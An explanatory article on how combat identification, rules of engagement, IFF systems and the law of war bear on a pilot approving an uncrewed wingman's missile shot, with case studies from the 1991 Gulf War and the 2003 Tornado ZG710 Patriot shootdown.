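# Combat identification and the pilot's approval of an uncrewed wingman's missile shot

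## What happens when an uncrewed wingman fires a missile

An uncrewed wingman is a combat aircraft with nobody aboard that flies with crewed aircraft and takes tasks from the people in them. The US Air Force calls its version a collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA. The Congressional Research Service describes CCAs as large jet-powered drones whose AI-driven software would take direction from human pilots. Their possible missions include air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare and reconnaissance. Air combat is the main mission for the first fleet, according to Trevithick (2026) in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. A wingman adds missiles and sensors to a fight without risking another pilot. It also costs at most about a third as much as an F-35, or roughly $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General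 Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

The wingman may fire a missile only when a person approves. The target is usually beyond visual range, too far away for the pilot to recognize by eye. The pilot instead sees a symbol on a display with a label such as "hostile". Several machines, and perhaps several people, have contributed to that label before the pilot acts on it.

### The American program in December 2026

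The Air Force is buying CCAs in stages called increments. Increment 1 consists of two designs, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. (Prototypes carry an extra Y, as in YFQ-44A.) On June 17, 2026, the service ordered both into production. Its goals, given in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, were more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. The nearer goal has since grown to 500 or more Increment 1 aircraft by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

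In July 2026 the YFQ-44A fired a live AIM-120, the radar-guided missile that American and many allied fighters carry for long-range combat. The YFQ-42A fired one in November. Both shots were at simulated targets. Turkish and Australian uncrewed wingmen had already fired missiles at real target aircraft in late 2025.

F-22 pilots will be the first to direct the new aircraft from the air, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026), and in October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 for the first time. The pilot gave what *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) calls high-level directives, which means the pilot sets a task and the drone's software does the flying. Such tasks may resemble those in a trial with the MQ-20, a drone that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for a CCA. In that trial, the F-22 sent commands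 to change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and engage an airborne threat, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*.

Nobody can say yet exactly what an operational CCA will show the pilot before a shot, because the Air Force has not chosen a main supplier for the software that flies the mission. It buys this software separately from the aircraft. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply it, and the service plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force has also required every supplier to follow a common government-owned architecture, so that it can move software between airframes and update it often. What the pilot sees may therefore change from year to year.

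### One shot, from detection to result

A shot beyond visual range has eight steps: detect, track, identify, decide to engage, approve, launch, guide, and assess. Suppose an F-22 pilot is directing two wingmen flying some way ahead. An early-warning aircraft, a converted airliner with a large radar and a crew of operators, is circling far behind them. Another aircraft is approaching the wingmen from 70 kilometers away.

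Machines detect the aircraft. A radar may pick up an echo of its own pulses, an infrared sensor may register the aircraft's heat, or a receiver may pick up the aircraft's radar transmissions. The sensor can be on a wingman, the F-22, the early-warning aircraft or a ship, or on the ground. A single radar echo gives little more than a position at one instant, and it may come from weather, a flock of birds or noise in the receiver.

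To follow an aircraft from its echoes, a computer builds a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. It calculates a course and speed from the first few detections and predicts where the next one should be. If a detection arrives close to the prediction, the computer adds it to the track and corrects the estimate. If none arrives, the computer keeps extending the track along the last known course for a while, then drops it. Human operators can start, correct or delete tracks, but in a busy sky they leave most of this to the software.

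When several sensors follow the same aircraft, fusion software matches their reports and combines them into one track with one identity. Without it, the pilot would see several symbols for one airplane. The reports travel between aircraft by data link, a radio network over which computers exchange tracks and other information without anyone speaking. American and allied forces mainly use Link 16, which lets the F-22 pilot see on the display an aircraft that the F-22's own sensors have never detected.

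A track can be accurate without showing whose aircraft it is. It records position, height, speed and heading, and a bomber and an airliner can match on all four. The track's identity is a separate label, such as friend, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile. Combat identification is the process of establishing that identity well enough to decide whether to use a weapon. The evidence can include a coded reply from the aircraft's transponder, the form of its radar echo, its emissions, where it took off and how it flies. Software on any of the aircraft, an operator on the early-warning aircraft, a controller on the ground or the pilot may propose an identity, and each may have evidence that the others lack.

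One identification mistake is a false hostile, a friendly or neutral aircraft whose track is labeled hostile. Acting on that label results in fratricide (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces) if the aircraft is friendly, or in civilian deaths if it is an airliner. The opposite mistake leaves an enemy aircraft labeled unknown or friendly while it closes to within firing range. A force that requires more evidence before labeling an aircraft hostile will have fewer false hostiles but, other things being equal, will miss more enemy aircraft.

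Next someone decides to engage, which means deciding to attack this aircraft and assigning a shooter. A commander or controller can make that decision, or the pilot can if the commander has delegated the authority. Software can help by ranking the targets or working out which wingman has the better shot. It could in principle make the whole assignment and propose it to the pilot.

The U.S. Air Force reserves the approval step for people. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, its announcement of the July firing, it wrote that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon belongs exclusively to a human operator. In the example the F-22 pilot approves the shot, but "operator" is a broader term than "pilot", so a person at a ground station could also satisfy the rule.

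After that the aircraft takes over again. In the same announcement General Dale White, who oversees the service's most important weapons programs, said the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". A firing sequence ordinarily includes turning toward the target, passing its position and motion to the missile, and releasing the missile at a suitable moment. White did not list the parameters, but they matter because an approval that covers one target for five seconds leaves the pilot with much more of the decision than one that covers an area for ten minutes.

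The AIM-120 first uses its own navigation system to fly toward the target's predicted position. Because the target may turn, an aircraft that still holds the track sends the missile corrections by radio. Near the end, the missile switches on a small radar in its nose and homes on the echo. The corrections are needed because the target can travel far during the missile's flight. If the missile is fired from 70 kilometers away and averages 900 meters per second, and the target approaches at 300, they meet after about 58 seconds. In that time the target covers about 17 kilometers. The sensors have to hold the track for most of that minute without confusing the target with other aircraft nearby. The missile's radar can't correct a mistaken identification, because friendly and hostile aircraft both return an echo.

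The last step is assessment, the attempt to find out what the missile did. A sensor may record a flash or falling debris. Perhaps more often, the track just ends, which is weak evidence because an aircraft that dives toward the ground can also disappear from radar. Software can flag the change. A person, or software if commanders allow it, then judges whether the target is gone and whether to fire again. If the target was misidentified, this may be the first time anyone has reason to suspect it, and they may find out through a search for a missing friendly aircraft.

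In the July test, Anduril's software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired, according to the company's account in *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026). This covers the later part of the sequence well and is an achievement. But the target was digital, so nobody had to work out the nationality of a real aircraft. The test therefore provides evidence about tasking and launching, but hardly any about identification.

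### Three decisions that people run together

Shooting down an enemy aircraft involves three decisions, and different people or machines may make each of them, though it is natural to attribute them all to the pilot who approves the shot.

One question is what the target is. This is a question of fact, so more evidence can improve the answer but an order cannot.

Another question is whether the target may be attacked. The answer depends on law, the commander's orders and the rules of engagement, which are the instructions on when forces may use weapons. Even a correctly identified enemy fighter may be off limits because it is over a neutral country or because a ceasefire began an hour ago. An unidentified aircraft, on the other hand, may become a lawful target because it has just opened fire.

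Even if the aircraft is an enemy and the rules permit an attack, the pilot must still decide whether the wingman should fire now. The pilot may hold fire because a friendly fighter is crossing behind the target, another missile is already on its way to it, or the enemy could turn and outrun a shot from this distance. Waiting twenty seconds might allow a better shot, or it might let the enemy fire first.

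The Air Force's rule covers the last of these. It reserves weapon release for a person but doesn't specify who or what must first identify the target. A pilot who reads "hostile" on the display, checks the range and the surrounding traffic, and approves the shot has followed the rule, even if software alone produced the label. Pilots of crewed fighters have also long relied on controllers and computers to identify distant aircraft. Still, "a human decides" suggests human control over the whole process, while the rule requires it only for weapon release.

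### What distance takes away

The eye can contribute little to identifying an aircraft 70 kilometers away. At that distance, an aircraft 19 meters long, about the length of an F-22, spans just under one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) when seen from the side. Normal eyesight can't separate detail much finer than that, so the aircraft would be a dot at best. It would have to come within about six and a half kilometers to span ten arcminutes, which might be enough to make out a shape. An approaching aircraft would be even harder to make out because it is usually seen from the front.

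The pilot therefore sees a symbol that summarizes the evidence. One track may be marked hostile because two independent sensors agreed a moment ago, and another because an operator made a reasonable guess three minutes ago. The two can look the same unless the display is designed to show the difference. The pilot may be able to call up more detail or ask over the radio, but both take time, and the missile's whole flight in the example above lasts less than a minute.

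Distance also makes it practical to divide the work among aircraft. In an Australian test in December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, Boeing's uncrewed wingman, fired an AIM-120 while working with an E-7 early-warning aircraft and a crewed F/A-18F fighter, according to Defense Daily's *Ghost Bat CCA Fires AMRAAM In Manned-Unmanned Demo Against Fighter-Class Drone*. Militaries want this arrangement because the aircraft with the best radar can stay far back and the one that goes forward has no pilot to lose. But the aircraft that fires may not be the one that identified the target, and the person who approves the shot may be aboard neither. In the F-22 example, an operator on the early-warning aircraft could label the target hostile, the F-22 pilot could approve the shot, and a wingman could fire, without the evidence for the label ever leaving the early-warning aircraft.

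The pilot may have information about the target besides the label on the display. A briefing before takeoff may have covered where friendly aircraft would be and when. The F-22 has its own sensors, and the pilot can hear other people on the radio and may notice that the supposed enemy is flying in a way that makes no sense for an enemy. How much of this information is available in the seconds before a shot, and how much of it is independent of the label, varies from shot to shot. So for each approval, one has to ask what the pilot knows about the target that did not come from the machine.

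## What must be known before an aircraft may be declared hostile

A commander usually decides before the flight how much evidence it takes to call an aircraft hostile. Sensors can detect a missing transponder reply, a radar of an enemy type or a takeoff from an enemy airfield, and the identification criteria set out which of these facts justify the label. The rules of engagement set out what the label then permits. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), since replaced by a 2023 edition, American aircrews normally find these rules in the special instructions that come with the air tasking order, the document that assigns the day's flights.

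The criteria form a logic tree. Suppose an operator or software on the early-warning aircraft applies a simple one to the aircraft 70 kilometers from the two wingmen. If that aircraft has given a valid reply to a coded question from the IFF (identification friend or foe) system, it is a friend. If it has not replied but is on an airline route and matches a flight plan, it is neutral. Otherwise the operator looks for signs that it is an enemy. The aircraft stays unknown if there are none, becomes suspect if there is one, and becomes hostile if there are two from separate sources.

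Real decision trees have more branches, and the services don't publish them. ALSSA, an office that writes procedures for all the American services, covers combat identification in *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023) but keeps the appendices on a classified network. Public documents therefore show what kinds of evidence count and who decides, but not how much evidence is currently required.

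### The six standard identities

NATO forces sort tracks into six main identities. A further label, pending, marks a track that nobody has evaluated yet. The table lists the usual permissions, which a commander can tighten or loosen.

| Identity | Meaning | May friendly forces attack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Belongs to one's own or an allied force | No |
| Assumed friend | Probably a friend, judging by its characteristics, behavior or origin | No |
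| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces, like most airliners | No |
| Unknown | Evaluated, but still without an identity | Normally no, though the loosest rules allow it |
| Suspect | Possibly hostile, judging by its characteristics, behavior or origin | Normally no; the usual response is to follow it, intercept it or gather more evidence |
| Hostile | A threat to friendly forces, judging by its characteristics, behavior or origin | Yes, if the rules of engagement allow it and someone with the authority agrees |

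NATO defines "hostile" by threat, not nationality, in its *Glossaire OTAN de termes et définitions (anglais et français)* (2019), and adds that "Designation as hostile does not necessarily imply clearance to engage." An airliner from the enemy's country does not become hostile merely because of its flag. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that even an adversary's civilian aircraft may use an international air corridor until the proper authority closes it.

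If an aircraft attacks, or clearly shows that it is about to, a unit commander may respond in self-defense, whatever the aircraft's label in the table. How far this right extends is less certain when the aircraft under attack is an uncrewed wingman, which has no crew to protect. The U.S. Air Force notes that the right of self-defense may or may not include defending others, and that the special instructions normally specify whether it does. An F-22 pilot who sees an unknown aircraft fire on an uncrewed wingman would need to know whether those instructions extend self-defense to drones.

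### What a commander can require

The most cautious rule requires the pilot to see the target before firing. The pilot may be able to see markings, weapons and damage, and doesn't need a transponder or a data link to do so. But the rule sacrifices most of the advantage of a long-range missile. If the F-22 and the approaching aircraft each fly at 300 meters per second, they take about 106 seconds to close from 70 kilometers to 6.5 kilometers, where the pilot might make out a shape. The enemy can fire during nearly all of that time. An uncrewed wingman could reduce this disadvantage by flying ahead with a camera, but the enemy would still have time to fire.

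Visual identification is also unreliable. According to a trade-journal review quoted in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), the Soviet Su-27 resembles the American F-14 from directly ahead or behind and can resemble the F-16 from other angles. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard.

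Beyond visual range, a commander must choose between requiring proof that the target is an enemy and accepting a lack of proof that it is a friend. Air defense units on the ground know these alternatives as weapons control statuses. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything not identified as friendly. (The third status, "weapons hold", forbids firing except in self-defense or on a specific order.)

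Whether a missing IFF reply justifies firing depends heavily on how many friendly and enemy aircraft are flying. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 friendly and 10 enemy aircraft are flying, and 3 percent of the friendly ones fail to reply. Fifteen friends and ten enemies will then be silent, so most of the silent aircraft are friends. With 200 aircraft on each side, the same failure rate leaves 6 friends among 206 silent aircraft. Firing at silent aircraft would be reckless in the first case and perhaps tolerable in the second. After the Cold War, the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, similarly argued that where the United States dominates the air, a random unidentified aircraft is probably friendly, so a missing reply would probably not justify firing.

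Proving that an aircraft is an enemy is harder. An enemy aircraft won't identify itself as one, and a weak or ambiguous signal may leave it labeled unknown. Knowing the type of aircraft may not be enough either, because both sides can fly the same type.

A commander can also require two sources to agree. Suppose 100 enemy and 400 friendly aircraft approach, and one source marks 90 percent of the enemies and 2 percent of the friends as hostile. If one source is enough, the force attacks 90 enemies and 8 friends. If two equally accurate, independent sources must agree, it attacks 81 enemies and an average of 0.16 friends, or about one friend in every six such battles.

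Nearly all of that safety comes from the sources being independent. If the second source repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both rely on the same mistaken report, the force will attack about four friendly aircraft, each identified as hostile by both sources. Knowing how many sources agree is therefore of little use to a pilot who doesn't know where each one got its information.

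The two-source rule isn't always safer, either. Assume that every engaged aircraft is shot down and that each missed enemy goes on to destroy half a friendly aircraft on average. The force then loses 13 friendly aircraft under the single-source rule, 8 to mistakes and 5 to enemy fire, and fewer than 10 under the two-source rule. But if each missed enemy destroys one friendly aircraft, the losses are 18 and about 19, so the single-source rule is slightly better. A force that never fires commits no fratricide but loses heavily to the enemy. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted more generally that the rules that produce the fewest casualties are usually not the ones that produce the least fratricide.

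The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept the same trade, for example during a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles that may carry weapons of mass destruction. A commander may then accept weaker identification and more risk to friendly forces, because a single missile that gets through could do far more damage than a mistaken shot.

### Identification by route, height and origin

A force can also identify aircraft by where and how they fly, which the Joint Chiefs call procedural identification. Planners assign friendly aircraft corridors, heights and times, and controllers assume that any aircraft keeping to them is friendly. An aircraft that breaks these rules and has not been positively identified may be assumed hostile. The method needs no special equipment on the target and works against an enemy who stays silent. However, a damaged or lost friendly aircraft can break the rules too, and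 an enemy who discovers a corridor can fly down it.

Armies and air forces have long protected their own fighters from ground-based missiles by reserving some airspace for missiles and some for fighters, so that a missile battery can treat anything in its zone as an enemy. Long-range missiles such as the Patriot made this division wasteful, because a battery could reach far into the fighters' zone. In the early 1990s the American services tested putting missiles and fighters in the same airspace. The Defense Science Board reported simulated fratricide above 30 percent in some of these tests. It considered the rates too high to take literally and blamed a lack of practice with a complicated procedure, but the result still suggests that the separate zones had been preventing a lot of fratricide.

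An aircraft's origin can be stronger evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that few people would doubt whose fighter it is if an early-warning aircraft tracks it without interruption from takeoff at an enemy airfield. The evidence fails once the fighter passes behind a mountain or comes so close to a friendly aircraft that the radar merges them. When the two echoes separate again, the radar can't show which one came from the enemy airfield. Airfields may also have civilian users. Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which Iranian military aircraft also used.

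American doctrine also permits formation assessment, in which an operator gives the identity of one aircraft to others that seem to be flying with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "guilt by association" and warn that it raises both the risk to friends and the chance of protecting an enemy. A pilot with wingmen may therefore see four hostile symbols on a display when someone has identified only one of the aircraft.

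### The 1991 rule

In the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, a coalition fighter pilot generally needed three things before firing beyond visual range, according to the Defense Science Board. The target had to give no friendly IFF reply. A sensor, such as a receiver that recognized the target's radar transmissions, had to give a positive indication that the target was hostile. A source outside the fighter, usually the crew of an E-3 AWACS or Navy E-2C early-warning aircraft, also had to agree.

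Each requirement covered a weakness in the others. A friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder could fail to reply. An aircraft of a type the enemy flew could belong to an ally, because coalition and Iraqi forces flew some of the same types. The early-warning crew could see a wider area and might know where the target had taken off, but they could confuse one track with another.

The rule kept some fighters from taking shots. The Board's example is the F/A-18, which could not meet the requirements with the equipment it carried. Two Navy F/A-18 pilots did shoot down two MiG-21s on the first day of the war, after a warning from an E-2C crew, so the Board overstates the problem when it writes that such aircraft could not participate. Still, the handicap may have led the Pentagon to spend more than $200 million fitting 450 F/A-18s with IFF interrogators, the devices that send the coded question.

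The rule may also have contributed to a pilot's death. On the first night, an Iraqi MiG-25 almost certainly shot down the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Commander Scott Speicher, who died. According to later accounts, another F/A-18 pilot had found the MiG on radar shortly before but held fire because an AWACS crew couldn't confirm that it was hostile. If those accounts are right, the rule worked as its writers intended and left an enemy aircraft free to attack.

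The coalition lost no aircraft to its own fire. An Air Force white paper from April 1991, hosted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits the service with 31 of the coalition's 35 kills. Pilots could see some of those targets, so the rule for long-range shots applied to fewer than 35 kills.

The rule deserves only part of the credit for the clean record of 1991. Iraq sent up few aircraft, so the coalition could afford to let some escape and could keep its ground-based missiles almost entirely out of the air battle. The Defense Science Board describes the missiles as "weapons tight", while the Office of Technology Assessment puts Patriot on permanent "weapons hold" against aircraft. Friendly aircraft strayed into the Army's air defense areas many times, and under looser rules some of them might have been shot down. A larger Iraqi air force would have forced the coalition to accept more risk,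 so the 1991 record is weak evidence of how the same rule would perform against an equal opponent.

### Who declares and who orders

American doctrine separates the authority to identify an aircraft from the authority to attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe three permissions:

- Identification authority is the power to give a track an identity such as hostile.
- Commit authority is the power to prepare an attack, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile battery to track the target.
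- Engagement authority is the power to decide on the attack itself.

All three start with the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation. That commander normally delegates identification authority to the area air defense commander, who may pass it on to regional or sector commanders, and they to the people watching the tracks. Engagement authority can be delegated the same way, but a commander may keep it at a higher level so that a junior unit can't widen a conflict by accident. People flying offensive missions usually have more discretion, and the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) gives their units significant latitude over the details.

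In the F-22 example, a sector commander might commit the wingmen against a target that the early-warning crew had declared hostile. The F-22 pilot might hold engagement authority or have to ask for it. The pilot's approval would be the last permission in either case, but it would also be the decision to attack only if the pilot held engagement authority.

An aircraft can be identified under proper authority without a person having examined its track. Aegis warships and Patriot batteries can assign identities automatically, in a mode the Joint Chiefs describe as having "no man in the loop". This saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but the Joint Chiefs list dangers that include friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection for the enemy. When such a system identifies an aircraft, the human judgment involved may be limited to approving the criteria weeks earlier.

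### What the law requires

Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law but not looser. The main treaty text is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not civilian. States generally read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A pilot doesn't have to wait for a perfect identification while under fire, but has less excuse for not radioing to check when there is time and the radio works.

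The Protocol also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. If it is unclear whether an object normally used by civilians is serving the military, the attacker must presume that it is not. An airliner seems to fall under this presumption, but an unidentified radar track is a harder case because the attacker does not know what kind of object it is.

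The Protocol's detailed rules on attacks chiefly concern civilians on land. For operations in the air, including a shot between aircraft, Article 57 separately requires "all reasonable precautions", which is arguably a softer standard. A manual on air and missile warfare that a group of experts published through Harvard University in 2009 isn't a treaty, but it closes much of this gap. It calls for all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective, using the best means available given how immediate the threat is.

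The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to state that commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

The legal protection for civilian aircraft does not cover a friendly fighter. Orders and rules of engagement protect it from fratricide, and a commander can relax them in ways that the law would not allow for an airliner. The legal duty to check the target falls on the pilot who approves a wingman's shot as well as on whoever labelled the target hostile, because the pilot is deciding on an attack. A feasible check for the pilot may be as simple as asking the early-warning crew why they called the target hostile.

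## Asking an aircraft to identify itself

The quickest way to find out whose aircraft a radar has detected is to ask it by radio, which is how IFF works. An interrogator sends a coded question, and if the aircraft carries a transponder that recognizes the question, it sends back a coded answer. British and American engineers built the first transponders around the time of the Second World War because early radar operators could detect aircraft but couldn't tell which side they belonged to.

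An aircraft that answers correctly is almost certainly a friend. Aircraft that don't answer are harder to identify, because some of them are friends too.

### How the exchange works

The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar beam, so the question goes mainly toward the object the radar has just detected. In Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF that American forces used for decades, the question is a burst of radio pulses at 1,030 megahertz. Four pulses set the timing and up to 32 more carry an encrypted message, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*.

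The transponder checks the message against a secret key, which someone has to load beforehand. It replies only if the message passes, by sending three pulses at 1,090 megahertz in every direction.

The interrogator then has to work out which aircraft answered. Its antenna gives the direction, and the delay before the answer arrives gives the distance. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a microsecond, so a question and its answer need about 467 microseconds to cover 70 kilometers each way. A computer subtracts the time the transponder took to reply, calculates where the answer came from and compares that position with the radar tracks. If one matches, the computer attaches the answer to it, and the display can mark that aircraft as a friend.

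Matching an answer to the right aircraft is harder when aircraft fly close together. In the older, unencrypted modes, an answer lasts about 20 microseconds, long enough for radio waves to travel 6 kilometers. Because the signal makes a round trip, the answers of two aircraft in the same beam overlap if their distances from the interrogator differ by less than about 3 kilometers. A beam 3 degrees wide, which is a plausible figure, is almost 4 kilometers across at a distance of 70 kilometers, so a loose formation fits inside it. The interrogator may fail to read either answer, or the computer may attach one aircraft's answer to its neighbor's track.

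Military aircraft also answer unencrypted questions. Mode 1 is for military use only, while Mode 3 is the same as the basic mode that air traffic controllers use for airliners. An airliner can therefore give a controller its code and height, but, like an enemy bomber, it can't answer an encrypted Mode 4 question because it doesn't have the key.

### A reply is strong evidence and silence is weak evidence

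A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because only friendly forces are supposed to have the keys. An aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy, but several other groups don't reply either, so silence is weak evidence. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a companion chapter from the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 report, calls systems that depend on the target's help "really just friend identifiers."

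The evidence is weaker or stronger depending on the mix of aircraft, as in the earlier example of 500 friends and 10 enemies, and on how reliably friends reply. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 friendly and 5 hostile aircraft are flying, and that the hostile ones never reply.

| Share of friends that reply | Silent friends, on average | Silent enemies | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile |
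|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 | 5 | 21% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 5 | 51% |
| 99% | 0.95 | 5 | 84% |
| 99.7% | 0.29 | 5 | 95% |

An aircraft that does not reply is more likely to be hostile. If 5 percent of aircraft are hostile and 95 percent of friends reply, a silent aircraft has a 51 percent chance of being hostile, so a force that fired at every silent aircraft would hit about as many friends as enemies. Silence multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of friends that reply. At 95 percent the multiplier is 20, which turns odds of 5 to 95 into odds of 100 to 95.

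Neutral aircraft make silence even weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If the example includes 10 airliners as well, and 95 percent of friends reply, the chance that an aircraft that doesn't answer the encrypted question is hostile falls from 51 to 25 percent. An operator can rule out most airliners by their Mode 3 codes and flight plans, but that takes a separate check.

Asking again can help when a friendly aircraft's silence has a temporary cause. If friends miss 5 percent of questions only because of brief problems, such as a wing blocking the signal, then a friend will rarely miss two independent questions in a row. An aircraft that stays silent twice is then hostile with a probability of about 95 percent. But if the silent friends all have dead transponders, they will miss the second question too, and the probability stays at 51 percent. The operator can't tell from the two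 unanswered questions alone which case applies.

Whether a 51 percent chance that an aircraft is an enemy justifies a shot depends on how much damage an enemy could do if it got through. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Navy fighter pilots around an aircraft carrier treated an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could prove it was friendly or at least no threat. Ignoring a failure to reply was more dangerous there, but the failure was no stronger evidence that the aircraft was an enemy.

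### Why friends fall silent

Transponders break, sometimes without the crew knowing. A working transponder may have the wrong key or an expired one. Mode 4 keys changed daily, according to a January 2022 article in the trade magazine European Security & Defence, so an aircraft that still had the previous day's key could not take part in the exchange.

Crews also switch transponders off, on purpose or by mistake. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had turned off IFF when entering enemy airspace in the Vietnam War, because they feared a reply would give away their position. A pilot who does this has to remember to turn it back on before meeting friendly missile batteries on the way home.

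An aircraft's own body can block the signal. According to European Security & Defence, aircraft need one antenna on top and another underneath to answer both an early-warning aircraft above them and a radar on the ground. If one antenna fails, the aircraft may answer some interrogators and not others, and which ones it answers can change when it turns.

Allies may carry different equipment. In the early 1990s, few American allies used the system that included Mode 4. By 2022 NATO had moved to its successor, Mode 5, but India and South Africa still used Mode 4, which is incompatible with Mode 5. An Indian fighter on a joint operation could have a working transponder and still not answer an interrogator that used only Mode 5.

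The fault can also be on the side that asks. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had IFF trouble before it mistakenly shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) traces the shootdown to rushed training and failed equipment.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

A US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry, which had access to the data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

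The crew had no reason to think that their IFF had failed. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF question during the mission. It concluded that the system had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that some power failures might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. The crew did not know that they needed to use their procedures for flying home without IFF.

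The investigation took twelve months, partly because the research company QinetiQ carried out a separate study of the aircraft's IFF, according to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*. Even then, the Board could conclude only that a power failure was the most likely explanation. A missile crew could not have worked out why the Tornado did not identify itself in the time it had, when a year of investigation had not settled the question.

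The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent toward the base, the crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's transmissions, coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF question and received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defense, as the rules of engagement allowed, and their missile hit the Tornado at a height of about 5,500 meters.

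The Patriot computer had labeled the Tornado a hostile missile. It recognized such missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado happened to fit them as it descended toward its base. The Board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the known threat from Iraq.

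The missing IFF reply may also have counted twice. The software had already used it to produce the label "anti-radiation missile", so a crew that saw both the label and the missing reply could mistake them for two separate reasons to fire. Only the flight path and the other radar characteristics were separate evidence, and they were too loosely defined to add much.

The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Board thought that with that picture they would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which every coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although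 a Mode 1 question might also have gone unanswered if the Tornado's whole system had lost power.

Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The Board believed that the software would have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little training on false alarms. The training was reasonable for a war in which anti-radiation missiles were common, because a crew that waits while one approaches may be killed within a minute.

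In Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, according to the Defense Science Board's review of the Patriot's performance (2005). All nine were ballistic missiles, not the kind of weapon the crew thought it saw. The Board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1. If 99 percent of friends had replied to IFF, there would still have been about 40 friends that did not reply for each enemy. For a flight path to make the odds even, an enemy missile would have to be 40 times as likely to fly it as a friendly aircraft that did not reply. The calculation is crude because the flights were spread over a month, but criteria as broad as the Patriot's were unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

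In practice the reply rate was probably below 99 percent. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" and that training exercises had already shown this many times. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also noted that about 60 Patriot units had watched so many flights that they had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Two such mistakes led to shots at coalition aircraft that killed three people, including the Tornado's crew.

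A British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and the RAF Board's twelve recommendations addressed several causes. The published ones include more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange a question and a reply with a control authority after takeoff, and that every kind of IFF failure should trigger a cockpit warning. That check after takeoff would probably have exposed ZG710's fault while the aircraft was still near its base.

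The Defense Science Board called for a repaired Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and better sharing of tracks between Patriot batteries and other air defenses. It also wanted Patriot crews to have more control over a system that ran largely automatically. In this case, more control would have helped only if the crew also had more information, because a person who had to approve each step but saw only the label and the missing reply might well have fired anyway.

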